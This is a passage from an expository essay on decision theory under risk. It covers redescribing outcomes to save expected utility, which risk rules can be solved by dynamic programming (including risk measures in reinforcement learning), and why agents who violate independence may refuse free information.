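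Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, which treats outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. These principles prevent the axioms from becoming empty, but we must decide which preferences between outcomes are rational before we can apply the axioms. Two people can both accept independence and still disagree about the Allais preferences because they disagree about regret.

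A choice based on the same numbers can seem reasonable in one setting and absurd in another. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone playing Russian roulette must choose between two pistols, one with a 1/6 chance of killing them and the other with a 1/7 chance. The player values being saved by the second pistol half as much as being saved by the first. If the two results are independent, the player chooses the 1/6 chance of death, which Gelman and Mikhaeil call nonsensical. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrestee or demand bail. The arrestee has a 5/6 chance of avoiding rearrest if released and a 6/7 chance with bail. If these results are also independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14 per cent of cases and causes one in 12 per cent. A judge who gives twice as much weight to the rearrests that bail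 causes as to those it prevents will choose release. That is at least a defensible view about the use of state power, but no one has a comparable reason to care which pistol saved them.

Broome's rule also excludes some redescriptions that would fit people's choices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that people favour a policy more when told that it will save 600 of 1,000 lives than when told that 400 will die. We could explain this by saying that they value choosing options described in terms of survivors, but on reflection most would deny caring about that.

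### Outcomes that no one could be offered

Broome also raised a problem that remains even if the extra details are reasonable. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. If "$0 after turning down a certain $1 million" is an outcome, the agent must rank lotteries that contain this outcome even when no certain million was on offer. Similarly, Maurice must compare visiting Rome with staying at home after turning down mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because he cannot turn down mountaineering when his only options are Rome and home.

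Koch and colleagues prove that agents whose utilities depend on what would have happened can satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but their proof relies on the same assumption. In one of their examples, a doctor choosing between a new drug and the standard treatment must rank every policy, including giving the drug to exactly those patients whom it would save and the standard treatment would not. No doctor could carry out this policy, because no one can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. We can still imagine the policy and judge it good, so a realist about utility may accept the ranking. A constructivist has more difficulty, because no actual choice could reveal the ranking.

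Redescribing the outcomes also does not change the agent's behaviour. Koch and colleagues show that an agent who satisfies the axioms for the extended outcomes can violate them for the outcomes that actually occur. Even transitivity can fail if utility depends on which alternatives are available.

### Valuing what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson give up the independence axiom but still value options by averaging. They build on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in whose theory an option's desirability is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which the agent takes it, weighted by their probabilities given that option. They add counterfactual facts to these worlds, such as "I won nothing but would have won $1 million". An agent with the Allais preferences can then maximise average desirability. Jeffrey's axioms do not include independence, so these preferences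 do not violate them.

This approach separates two ideas that defenders of independence often combine. The usual coin-toss argument for independence, made by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1952, relies on the fact that heads and tails cannot both come up. Bradley and Stefánsson think this supports only what they call ethical actualism, the view that nothing matters except what actually happens. In the hospital example, ethical actualism implies that once Ann has the kidney, it doesn't matter whether Bob had a chance. Independence implies that, before the draw, the value of giving Ann the kidney on heads does not depend on who would get it on tails. An investor could accept ethical actualism and reject independence by caring about total risk when planning, but only about money once the result is known. Expected utility theory needs both conditions, and Bradley and Stefánsson think it unreasonable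 to require either.

In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) treat chances themselves as valuable. They examine a principle called Chance Neutrality, which requires someone who knows whether an event happened not to care how likely it was. Another principle, the Principal Principle, requires people to match their degrees of belief to known chances. Stefánsson and Bradley prove that the two principles together make the value of a chance proportional to its size, a condition they call Linearity. They accept the Principal Principle but deny that rationality requires Linearity, so they reject Chance Neutrality.

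Suppose a lottery gives a chance p of winning a prize with a utility of 1. Under Chance Neutrality, winning is worth 1 and losing 0 whatever p is, so the lottery is worth p. If one agent instead values winning at only p, the lottery is worth p × p = p² to them, as it is under Buchak's p² rule. If another agent values winning at 1 but losing at −p, the lottery is also worth p², because p − (1 − p)p = p². The first agent values a prize less when it was unlikely, and the second is more disappointed to miss a prize that was likely. Both make the same choices between such lotteries, so we cannot tell from those choices which description is right.

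### Pettigrew and Buchak

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. He wants to keep valuing acts by their average utility because he thinks an act's value should be an estimate of the utility it will produce. For example, if one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails, an expected-utility maximiser values each at 50, and someone with the p² rule values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that this does not mean the second agent will choose a worse act. The argument also applies only if we read risk-weighted values as estimates, and an agent can use them simply to rank gambles.

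Pettigrew's redescription, which he sets out in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), assigns utilities to pairs of outcomes and acts, such as "£50 from the safe option". To get the new utility of an outcome, he multiplies the old one by the weight that Buchak's rule gives the outcome and divides by its probability. Buchak applies this to a gamble with three outcomes and the p² rule:

| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Weight under the p² rule | Redescribed utility |
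|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 0.33 | 5.5 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 0.16 | 2.4 |

The ordinary average of the redescribed utilities is 4.14, the same as the gamble's risk-weighted value. Buchak had argued that any redescription would either leave the utilities almost unconstrained or assign inconsistent ones when outcomes tied. She accepts that Pettigrew avoids both problems, because the risk function fixes his new utilities and he treats tied outcomes as a single outcome.

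Her new objection is that the redescribed utilities do not even put the outcomes in a stable order. In the table, the best outcome has the lowest redescribed utility. Subtracting 3 from each original utility changes none of the agent's preferences between gambles, but the redescribed utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the best outcome comes second. If we subtract 5 instead, they become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best outcome comes first. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so these numbers can't measure how much the agent wants each redescribed outcome.

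This defeats Pettigrew's formula, but subtracting the same amount from every outcome avoids the problem. The gamble's mean utility is 4.8, which is 0.66 above its risk-weighted value. Subtracting 0.66 from each outcome gives utilities of 2.34, 4.34 and 5.34. The average is still 4.14, and the order does not depend on where we put the zero. Under this redescription, the agent thinks that having taken the gamble makes every outcome worse by 0.66.

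Buchak also objects that redescriptions of this kind confuse means with ends. In her theory, a cautious person wants only the money and is choosing how to pursue it. Pettigrew answers with an example from Bernard Williams, in which someone can reasonably think a prisoner's death worse if they cause it themselves than if a firing squad does. How an outcome comes about can therefore matter. But a killer is responsible for a death, and it is less clear why a gambler's £50 would be better or worse for coming from a risky option. Some people dislike having gambled. For those who don't, Buchak's description is more accurate, even if both descriptions predict the same choices.

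### Caring about plans and about being exploited

Redescribing outcomes could also protect agents from money pumps. After the coin lands heads, the investor with the 5 per cent limit might see its options as "B, as planned" and "A, after abandoning the plan", and prefer the first. Gustafsson calls this the Fine-Grained Approach. He objects, as he does to other forms of resolute choice, that the reason for adopting the plan no longer applies once the coin has landed.

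He also does not think it rational simply to hate being exploited, because a lost chance to keep an option for free is a sunk cost. Paying for an option while one could still keep it for free is irrational, but paying for it after that chance has gone need not be.

These are good objections to caring about plans or exploitation for their own sake. An agent that adds "and I was exploited" to an outcome only because the addition blocks the money pump is doing what Broome's limit is meant to prevent. But the objections do not apply equally to caring about every past fact. Bob's fair chance at the kidney is also in the past, and few people would call it irrational to care about that. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument against caring about risks already borne, and he acknowledges that restricting what people may rationally prefer goes beyond a purely formal decision theory.

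He also notes that outcomes described this finely may not fit into the decision problems that money pumps require. For example, "A, after abandoning the plan" can occur only if there was a plan to abandon, so a critic can't test the agent's consistency by putting that outcome in a decision problem without one. This is Broome's problem of impossible choices again.

### The chance of ruin as part of the outcome

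For an agent with a chance constraint, each outcome would have to include the plan's probability of disaster. Suppose the investor subtracts $1 million from the value of every outcome of any plan with more than a 5 per cent chance of debt. A is then worth $100,000 and B is worth $90,000. The half-and-half mixture of B and C is worth $95,000, and the half-and-half mixture of A and C is worth −$900,000. The investor has the same preferences that violated independence before, but now maximises an ordinary average of these values. A fixed penalty is not quite an absolute limit, because a high enough mean would outweigh it.

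But the investor must now prefer ending $20,000 in debt after a permitted gamble to ending with $105,000 after a forbidden one. This is a strange preference, since the investor adopted the limit to avoid debt, and Broome's rule lets us distinguish the outcomes only if the preference is rational. It might be rational for a trustee, who wrongs savers by exposing them to a forbidden risk even if the gamble succeeds. Someone investing their own money seems to have little reason to mind a risk that caused no loss.

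The problem of impossible choices is also worse here than in the case of regret, because the chance of debt is a feature of the lottery itself. Regret depends on an option outside the lottery, so we can at least imagine the same regret in a different lottery. But consider a lottery with equal chances of "$105,000 from a plan with a 4 per cent chance of debt" and "a $15,000 debt from a plan with an 8 per cent chance of debt". This lottery has a 50 per cent chance of debt, which contradicts both descriptions. The investor avoids violating independence only because mixing A with C changes the description of every outcome in A.

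Redescription also leaves open whether the outcome should include the chance of debt as it stood before the coin toss or as it stands afterwards. An investor with foresight still pays the trader $1,000 if it updates that chance after the toss, even though it maximises the average of its redescribed utilities.

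## Which rules can be followed one step at a time?

An agent that judges whole plans has many to compare. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times, and after each toss the agent chooses between two options. A plan must specify a choice for each of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of results, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 plans. Dynamic programming avoids this search by starting with the last choices. The agent finds the best option at each final decision point, replaces that point with the option's value, and then does the same one step earlier. Here it needs only 42 comparisons, one for each combination of toss results and earlier choices.

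This method finds the best plan only if the agent will still want to follow that plan later. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, uses an Allais-like problem and an agent who follows the p² rule to show how it can fail. In a version with the earlier numbers, the agent gets $1 million if any of 89 tickets out of 100 is drawn. On the other 11, it chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble is worth 1.65 by itself, so an agent working backwards selects it. But before the draw, planning to gamble amounts to L3, which this agent values at 0.9901, while planning to take the certain $1 million amounts to L4, which it values at 1. Because the agent expects to gamble, it would swap the whole opportunity for a certain prize with a utility of 0.995.

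Siniscalchi shows that we can describe this agent's foresight without dividing the agent into successive selves. When ranking decision problems, the agent prefers one that offers only the certain million after the draw to one that offers only the gamble. But it is indifferent between having only the gamble and having both options, because it expects to take the gamble. Foresight does not always help such agents. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) cites a problem in which people who overvalue immediate rewards act too early if they foresee their own weakness, and do worse in the long run than those who don't foresee it.

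### Gul and Lantto's theorem

By Hammond's theorem, only expected-utility maximisers can treat every later choice as a fresh problem and still carry out their best plans. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, asked which agents can come close. In their decision trees, the agent makes a choice, learns something, and then makes another choice. They assume that it is already consistent, as Machina's agent is, so that in every tree it carries out a plan whose overall lottery ranks highest. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it respects dominance. For such an agent, Gul and Lantto proved that four conditions are equivalent:

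- Solvability by dynamic programming. If two plans with the same first move are both best, the agent can combine later choices from one with later choices from the other. Suppose a commuter has two best plans, to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving in the rain and walking in the sun must then be just as good.
- Weak consequentialism. Suppose a best plan at the start leads to lottery P, and the agent later reaches a point where it can choose P or other lotteries that were all available at the start. Then choosing P must still be best. This is a weak form of separability. The agent has no reason to be disappointed, because P is still available, and no reason to be elated, because it has no new options.
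- Expected utility that depends on the tree. In each tree the agent chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, but its utility function may differ between trees.
- Betweenness. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them.

A fair coin shows why solvability implies betweenness. Suppose the agent is indifferent between P and Q, and will choose one of them after the coin lands. If it prefers the half-and-half mixture to both, its best plans are "P on heads, Q on tails" and "Q on heads, P on tails". Taking the heads choice from the first plan and the tails choice from the second gives P either way, which is worse. If it likes the mixture less than P and Q, its best plans are "P either way" and "Q either way", and combining them in the same way gives the mixture, which is worse. So the agent can combine its best plans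 freely only if it is indifferent between the mixture and P. Repeated halving, together with continuity, extends this to other proportions.

Weak consequentialism also rules out a preference for mixtures. Suppose the agent's favourite option is a fair toss between P and Q, and when the coin lands on P, it may toss again. Tossing was best at the start and is still available, so the condition implies that tossing again is best. But tossing again would reduce the overall chance of P to a quarter, so the agent would no longer have the mixture it wanted. Machina's mother, who refuses to toss again for the treat, violates even this condition. Gul and Lantto think her reasons concern fairness in giving out something indivisible, and are less relevant to rational choice under risk.

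Conversely, betweenness makes the indifference curves straight, though not necessarily parallel. The best lottery available in a tree lies on one of these lines, and every other available lottery lies on that line or on its worse side. An expected-utility maximiser whose indifference lines are all parallel to that line would choose the same plans. That maximiser can combine its best plans, so an agent that satisfies betweenness can too.

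Weighted utility and disappointment aversion therefore pass this test, while the p² rule and expected shortfall fail it. But an agent with weighted utility still needs to know about the rest of the tree to solve a branch. If V is the value of the whole tree, the agent should give each outcome x a utility of g(x)[u(x) − V], where g is its weight. For example, when an agent that gives $0 a weight of 11 faces the earlier choice between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, its decision depends on what the other 89 tickets pay. If they pay $1 million, V is 1, the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are −11, 0 and 1, and the agent takes the certain million. If they pay nothing, V is about 0.02, the utilities are −0.22, 0.98 and 1.98, and the agent gambles.

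Gul and Lantto suggest finding V by trial. The agent guesses a value, computes expected utilities with the matching function, and learns whether the best lottery is worth more or less than the guess. Each round halves the range of possible values. If prizes run from $0 to $5 million, the only lotteries left after ten rounds have certainty equivalents within about $5,000 of the best. This makes planning manageable, but a trader can still money-pump an agent that applies its ranking afresh after each draw.

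### A limit and a coin toss

The fixed limit on the chance of ruin violates betweenness in the way that causes the most trouble for step-by-step planning. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent. A safe lottery has a mean of $100,000 and no chance of ruin, and a risky one has a mean of $200,000 and a 10 per cent chance of ruin. The agent prefers the safe lottery to the risky one, but it prefers an even mixture to both, because the mixture has a mean of $150,000 and a 5 per cent chance of ruin, which just meets the limit. Now suppose the agent can choose between the two lotteries after a fair coin lands.

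| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Chance of ruin | Mean ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 100 |
| Safe | Risky | 5% | 150 |
| Risky | Safe | 5% | 150 |
| Risky | Risky | 10% | 200 |

The agent wants to choose between the lotteries by tossing a coin, but if it applies its limit afresh after the toss, it will reject the risky lottery whenever the coin selects it. Working backwards, it chooses the safe lottery on both heads and tails, which gives up $50,000 of mean wealth. It also can't combine its two best plans, because one combination is too cautious and the other exceeds the limit. So what it should do on heads depends on what it would have done on tails.

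Gul and Lantto's theorem does not cover this agent, because a fixed limit violates continuity. But the table shows the failure without the theorem, and the failure remains when a gradual penalty of (p/5)¹⁰ restores continuity. The safe lottery then scores 100, the risky one −824 and the mixture 149.

The agent can still work backwards if it solves each branch of the coin toss for every risk allowance it might set there. On either branch, the highest possible mean is $100,000 if the allowance is below 10 per cent and $200,000 otherwise. The two allowances must average 5 per cent, so the agent does best by giving one branch 10 per cent and the other zero. These step-by-step calculations recover the best plan, as long as the agent remembers its allowance.

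### Measuring risk at more than one date

A similar problem arises in finance when a bank measures its risk today and again next month, with more information. Its measures are time-consistent if any position that is certain to look at least as risky as another next month also looks at least as risky today. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) explains that such measures must have a recursive form, in which today's measure is applied to next month's. Gérard and colleagues prove a version of this with very few assumptions. If equal risks next month always imply equal risks today, then today's risk can depend on later outcomes only through next month's risk.

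Expected shortfall does not work this way. In an example from Gérard and colleagues, one position loses 3, 3, 2 and 1 in four equally likely cases, and another loses 1, 3, 2 and 2. Next month the bank will learn whether it is in one of the first two cases or one of the last two. If it then measures risk as the average loss in the worst half of the remaining cases, both positions will have a risk of 3 in the first two cases and 2 in the last two. Today, the worst half of all four cases gives the first position a risk of 3 and the second a risk of 2.5. If every loss on the first position is reduced by 0.1, the bank still prefers the second today but is certain to prefer the first next month.

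The entropic measure avoids this reversal. For a loss L, it is (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)], where E is the average and a higher γ means more risk aversion. With γ = 1, the first position will have a risk of 3 if the bank learns that it is in one of the first two cases, and 1.62 otherwise. Applying the measure to an even chance of 3 or 1.62 gives 2.53, the same as applying it to all four losses at once. The two calculations always agree, because the average of e^(γL) over all cases is the average of its averages within each event.

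Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that a time-consistent family of risk measures must be entropic, with the same γ at every date, under the following assumptions. Losses and gains are bounded, and new randomness arrives at every date, without end. The measures satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance, and assign zero risk to a position that never gains or loses anything. Today's risk depends only on the probability distribution of the final outcome (law invariance). The measure is also "relevant", meaning that a position with some chance of a loss and no chance of a gain has positive risk. The entropic family includes the mean loss (γ = 0) and the worst possible loss (γ = ∞) as limiting cases, and only these two are coherent in finance's sense.

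The constant absolute risk aversion in this theorem's conclusion comes from translation invariance. In a companion theorem, Kupper and Schachermayer drop that assumption. They show that, given strict monotonicity and some technical continuity conditions, the law-invariant and time-consistent certainty equivalents are exactly those of expected-utility maximisers with continuous, strictly increasing utility functions. These include the agent with the square-root utility function, whose absolute risk aversion falls as it gets richer, but not the agent with the p² rule.

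Even an entropic agent can become inconsistent if its risk aversion, γ, changes. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) examines what consistency remains. If γ can only rise, the agent accepts today anything it is certain to accept tomorrow, but it may also accept something it is certain to reject tomorrow. If γ can only fall, the agent may reject something today that it is certain to accept tomorrow.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that the uniqueness theorem holds even with only two periods. They attribute the theorem's strength to law invariance, under which risk does not depend on when the agent learns the result. Suppose two positions have the same chance of a loss, but the agent will learn the result of one tomorrow and of the other the day after. Law invariance requires their risks today to be equal. If we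 let risk depend on how information arrives, we can choose a separate measure for each step, including expected shortfall, and combine them into a time-consistent measure by applying each one to the result of the next.

We could also keep the original plan and adjust the later measures to fit it. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with any plan that no other plan uniformly beats, and constructs later measures that make the agent want to carry it out. Time consistency is therefore a weak requirement if we can tailor an agent's later preferences to its plan, as Machina does. It becomes restrictive when we also limit what those preferences may depend on.

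### When rewards add up

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, relies heavily on dynamic programming. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the program moves between states and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the reward and the next state. The program usually maximises the mean of its total reward. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which other features of the total reward's distribution it can maximise exactly by working backwards.

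They prove that any such feature must have two properties. The first is a form of independence, which is needed because the program's choice in one state cannot depend on what it would do in others. The second is that adding a fixed amount to both of two distributions never reverses their order, which is needed because the choice cannot depend on the rewards already earned. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a continuous feature with the first property ranks distributions as an expected utility does. Of these, only the mean and the exponential utilities also have the second property. Quantiles are not continuous, so the theorem does not cover them, but they fail the independence condition. Tracking the entire distribution of rewards at each step does not add any other features to this list.

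The theorem applies to a fixed number of steps with no discounting. If later rewards count for less, even an exponential utility can't be followed one step at a time unless the program adjusts its risk aversion at each step. Uncertainty about the model can be more restrictive. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that if a program applies a law-invariant risk measure to its uncertainty about which process it is in, dynamic programming works with neither expected shortfall nor the entropic measure.

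Failing the second property is less serious than failing the first. An agent with a square-root utility function and no money prefers a guaranteed $30 to a coin toss for $100, but if it already has $100, it prefers the toss. It can still work backwards if it keeps a running total of its earnings. That total depends only on what actually happened, whereas an agent that violates independence may need to know about branches that did not happen. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that including a running total in each state's description lets dynamic programming solve a wider range of problems.

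Expected shortfall can be handled this way too. The average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases equals the smallest value, over all levels a, of a plus 20 times the mean amount by which losses exceed a. For the portfolio with half of each bond, the minimum is at a = $50, where the formula gives 50 + 20 × 0.0016 × 50 = $51.60. Once the agent has fixed a, it is minimising an ordinary average and can work backwards with a running total of its losses. Marthe and colleagues note that such methods still take much more computation. The agent must also keep using the original a, which depends on how likely every branch was at the start. If it recalculates a after learning something, the reversal in the example with four cases can occur again.

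### Folding back one lottery at a time

Another approach, folding back, is to evaluate the last lotteries first, replace each with its certainty equivalent, and then apply the same rule to what remains. This makes the agent consistent, because a better lottery at a later stage always improves the whole lottery. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, call this condition compound independence. It is the independence axiom for lotteries with several stages, and it implies expected utility only if the agent also satisfies reduction, which means treating such a lottery as equivalent to the single-stage lottery found by multiplying out the probabilities. An agent that folds back with the p² rule gives up reduction.

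Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suspected that reduction was the critical axiom. In a passage that Dekel and colleagues quote, they hoped that changing it might allow for a "specific utility or disutility of gambling". In 1978, the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory of preferences over lotteries that unfold over time, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin later built on it.

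In *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, Chew and Epstein (1990) consider someone who must decide how much to consume each year. Their recursivity axiom requires the person to prefer a plan now if it will leave them with better prospects next year whatever happens. Their ordinal dominance axiom requires the person to prefer a plan if, for every possible lifetime of consumption, it gives them a better chance of one they rank at least as high. Chew and Epstein liken ordinal dominance to reduction. They prove that recursivity and ordinal dominance, with some less critical axioms, imply expected utility, so anyone who rejects expected utility must weaken one of the two.

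Kreps and Porteus, and Epstein and Zin, keep recursivity. Chew and Epstein weaken it instead, and assume that the person foresees their later choices and adapts to them. In the usual expected-utility model, a single number determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how reluctant they are to consume more in one year and less in another. Both approaches appeal to economists because giving up either axiom allows these two attitudes to vary separately.

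The drawback of giving up reduction is that the value of a lottery then depends on how many stages it has. With the p² rule and utility equal to money, a single draw with a 75 per cent chance of $100 is worth 0.75² × 100 = $56.25. Two coin tosses that pay $100 if either lands heads give the same chance of the same prize. After tails on the first toss, the remaining gamble is worth ¼ × 100 = $25. The first toss is therefore an even chance of $25 or $100, which is worth 25 + ¼ × 75 = $43.75. The agent would pay up to $12.50 to replace the two tosses with the single draw. Someone who dislikes suspense may have a reason to do this, but someone who cares only about the money seems to gain nothing by paying.

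Dekel and colleagues found that presentation matters similarly in games. Two players choose at the same time, but each may imagine moving first or second, which changes the order of the stages in the lottery that player faces. Compound independence guarantees an equilibrium, in which neither player wants to change strategy, if both imagine moving first, but there may be no equilibrium if both imagine moving second, even though the rules and payoffs are the same.

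Giving up reduction is a bigger problem for an investor with a limit on ruin. In the earlier case, the investor faces a 4 per cent chance of ruin in each of two years. Next year's lottery is within the limit, so the investor replaces it with a certain sum equal to its mean. This year's lottery then appears to carry only a 4 per cent chance of ruin, and the investor accepts it, although the total chance is 7.84 per cent. An agent that folds back with the 5 per cent quantile of wealth overlooks the second risk in the same way. Both are consistent from one year to the next, but an investor who adopted the limit to control the total chance of ruin needs reduction to work out that total.

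## Would such an agent refuse free information?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by receiving free information before making a choice. Information is free if getting it uses up no money, time or opportunities and does not affect the events on which the choice depends. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse gains $1 or loses $2, so it is better not to bet. Now suppose one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Someone who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the horse more likely to win and expect to gain ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = $0.25.

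To prove this, suppose the information answers some question. Write p(E) for the probability of answer E, and EU(f | E) for the expected utility of option f given that answer. An agent that chooses now must pick the same option whatever the answer, so its highest possible expected utility is the maximum over f of Σ p(E)EU(f | E). An agent that waits can pick a different option for each answer, so its expected utility is Σ p(E) max EU(f | E). The best option given each answer is at least as good as the option the agent would have picked now. The expected utility of waiting is therefore at least as high as that of choosing now, and it is higher if some possible answer would make the agent strictly prefer another option.

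The proof relies on adding up the contributions from the different answers. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with a government that sets a separate tax regime for each American state. If it wants only to maximise total income, it should choose the best regime for each state. If it also cares about inequality across the whole country, the best regimes for each state may not be best overall. An agent that cares about the spread of a whole lottery is like the government that cares about inequality.

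### The investor and the coin

The investor with the 5 per cent limit on debt gets C if a coin lands tails, and must choose between A and B for heads. Before the toss it would pick B, which gives a 4 per cent total chance of debt, but after seeing heads it would pick A, which makes the total 6 per cent. An investor that predicts this would pay to avoid seeing the coin before choosing, just as it pays the trader in the money pump.

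Learning the result of the coin toss would not help an expected-utility maximiser, which ranks A and B the same way whether or not it knows the result. It would harm the investor, because it would change the investor's choice without revealing anything about how A or B will turn out.

Wakker (1988) argued in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any violation of independence makes an agent averse to information in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. Before it chooses between A and B, we offer to tell it whether it will get C instead. If it accepts, it will choose A when it learns that it won't get C, so it faces the mixture of A and C. If it refuses, it can choose B and face the mixture of B and C, which it prefers.

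The argument does not require a limit or a guaranteed prize. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example with the p² rule and three cases with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One gamble pays 2, 1 and 0 in these cases and has a risk-weighted value of 0.28. Another pays −1, 4 and 0 and has a value of 0.14. If the agent learns that the third case has not occurred, the values become 1.11 and 1.22, so its preference reverses. Ye notes that if mixing only makes the agent indifferent, the argument needs a further assumption about dominance, as Gustafsson's money pump did.

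An agent that respects dominance does not refuse free information that removes all its uncertainty, because it can then get the best available outcome in every case. If the investor could learn in advance exactly what A would pay as well as how the coin would land, it would take A when A was going to succeed and B when A was going to fail. Its chance of debt would stay at 4 per cent, and its mean wealth would rise from $95,000 to $102,200. The investor would therefore accept this information, even though it refuses to learn the result of the coin toss alone.

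### A forecast that raises costs

Even complete information can be unwelcome under a rule that limits one quantity and optimises the mean of another. Planners in operations research, for example, often minimise an expected cost while keeping the chance of some failure below a limit. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) found a problem of this kind in which sample information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower one. Charnes and Cooper (1975), replying to Blau, treated these two results as separate parts of the dilemma.

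The same pattern appears in a simple case where a hospital orders a drug a week ahead. There is a 96 per cent chance that it will need 10 doses and a 4 per cent chance that it will need 100, and each dose costs $100. The hospital minimises its mean cost but accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of running short.

| Forecast | Chance of running short | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $1,000 |
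| Detects half of all surges, with no false alarms | 2% | $1,180 |
| Detects every surge | 0% | $1,360 |

Without a forecast, the hospital orders 10 doses and accepts the 4 per cent chance of a surge in demand. If it knows that a surge is coming, ordering 10 doses would make a shortage certain, so it must order 100. The better the forecast, the more often the hospital must place the larger order. A hospital that only wants to minimise its mean cost within the limit will therefore refuse both forecasts, and will be more averse to the perfect one.

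This hospital has a worse problem than the investor because its preferences violate dominance. When it is sure of a surge, it prefers paying for 100 doses to running short. Yet before the forecast, it prefers a plan in which it runs short in a surge to an otherwise identical plan in which it pays for 100 doses. The investor avoids this because its limit and its mean both concern wealth.

If the hospital instead treated a shortage as equivalent to losing $20,000, it would maximise expected utility and the perfect forecast would be worth $440 to it, but it would be following a different rule. In 1985 R. Jagannathan introduced a utility function into problems like Blau's, and information then had a normal value. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) answers that the new problem is not equivalent to the old one, so Jagannathan's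 result does not refute Blau's example. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, Nau also found it hard to explain the value of information while keeping the limit.

### The risk of being misled

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, accepts that it can be rational to avoid evidence before making a decision. Evidence can mislead someone into choosing an option that turns out worse than the one they would otherwise have taken. The possible benefits always make up for this risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but they may not for someone who gives more weight to bad outcomes.

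Looking at the coin makes the investor $15,000 richer in 48 per cent of cases and $110,000 poorer in 2 per cent. Someone who cared only about mean wealth would accept that, but it takes the investor over its limit. "Misleading" is still an odd word for this. After seeing heads, the investor has correct beliefs about A, including its 4 per cent chance of debt, but it no longer counts the risk from tails.

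Buchak also suggests that avoiding evidence might serve our practical goals but still be a mistake if the aim is accurate belief. Defenders of risk-averse rules could then agree that refusing free evidence is wrong in one respect. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that this compromise fails for Buchak's own theory, because someone who pursues accuracy in a risk-averse way will sometimes avoid evidence.

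In their example, a person has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.65 in some claim. A test will raise the credence to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6, with equal probability. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error and take the ordinary average, the test is worth taking, because it lowers the expected error from 0.2275 to 0.225.

This measure does not suit someone who follows the p² rule. If their credence were 0.65, they would judge 0.5 a better choice for accuracy, and it would be strange to hold one credence while judging another better in this way. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore use a measure that avoids the problem by dividing the squared error by the credence or by one minus the credence, whichever is larger. On this measure, the p² rule gives a score of −0.455 for skipping the test and −0.470 for taking it, so the person should skip the test even if they care only about accuracy.

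Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such cases exist for every smooth risk function that gives each probability between 0 and 1 a weight lower than the probability itself. They arise when the evidence is so weak that either result would barely change the person's credence and would leave it on the same side of one half. In practical decisions, by contrast, they arise only when the evidence is strong enough to change what the agent does, but not strong enough to remove most of the risk of a mistake.

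The result depends on applying the risk function to accuracy. Buchak regards the risk function as part of how someone pursues their aims in general, so it would be awkward to make an exception for accuracy and require people to maximise its expected value, whatever their attitude to risk about money. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether we should reject her theory or accept that avoiding evidence can be reasonable.

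### Looking and keeping to the plan

A resolute agent, who keeps to its original plan, has no reason to refuse free information. The resolute investor can watch the coin land heads and still choose B. Ye proves more generally that agents who are certain to be resolute should always weakly prefer a more informative source to a less informative one, if both are free.

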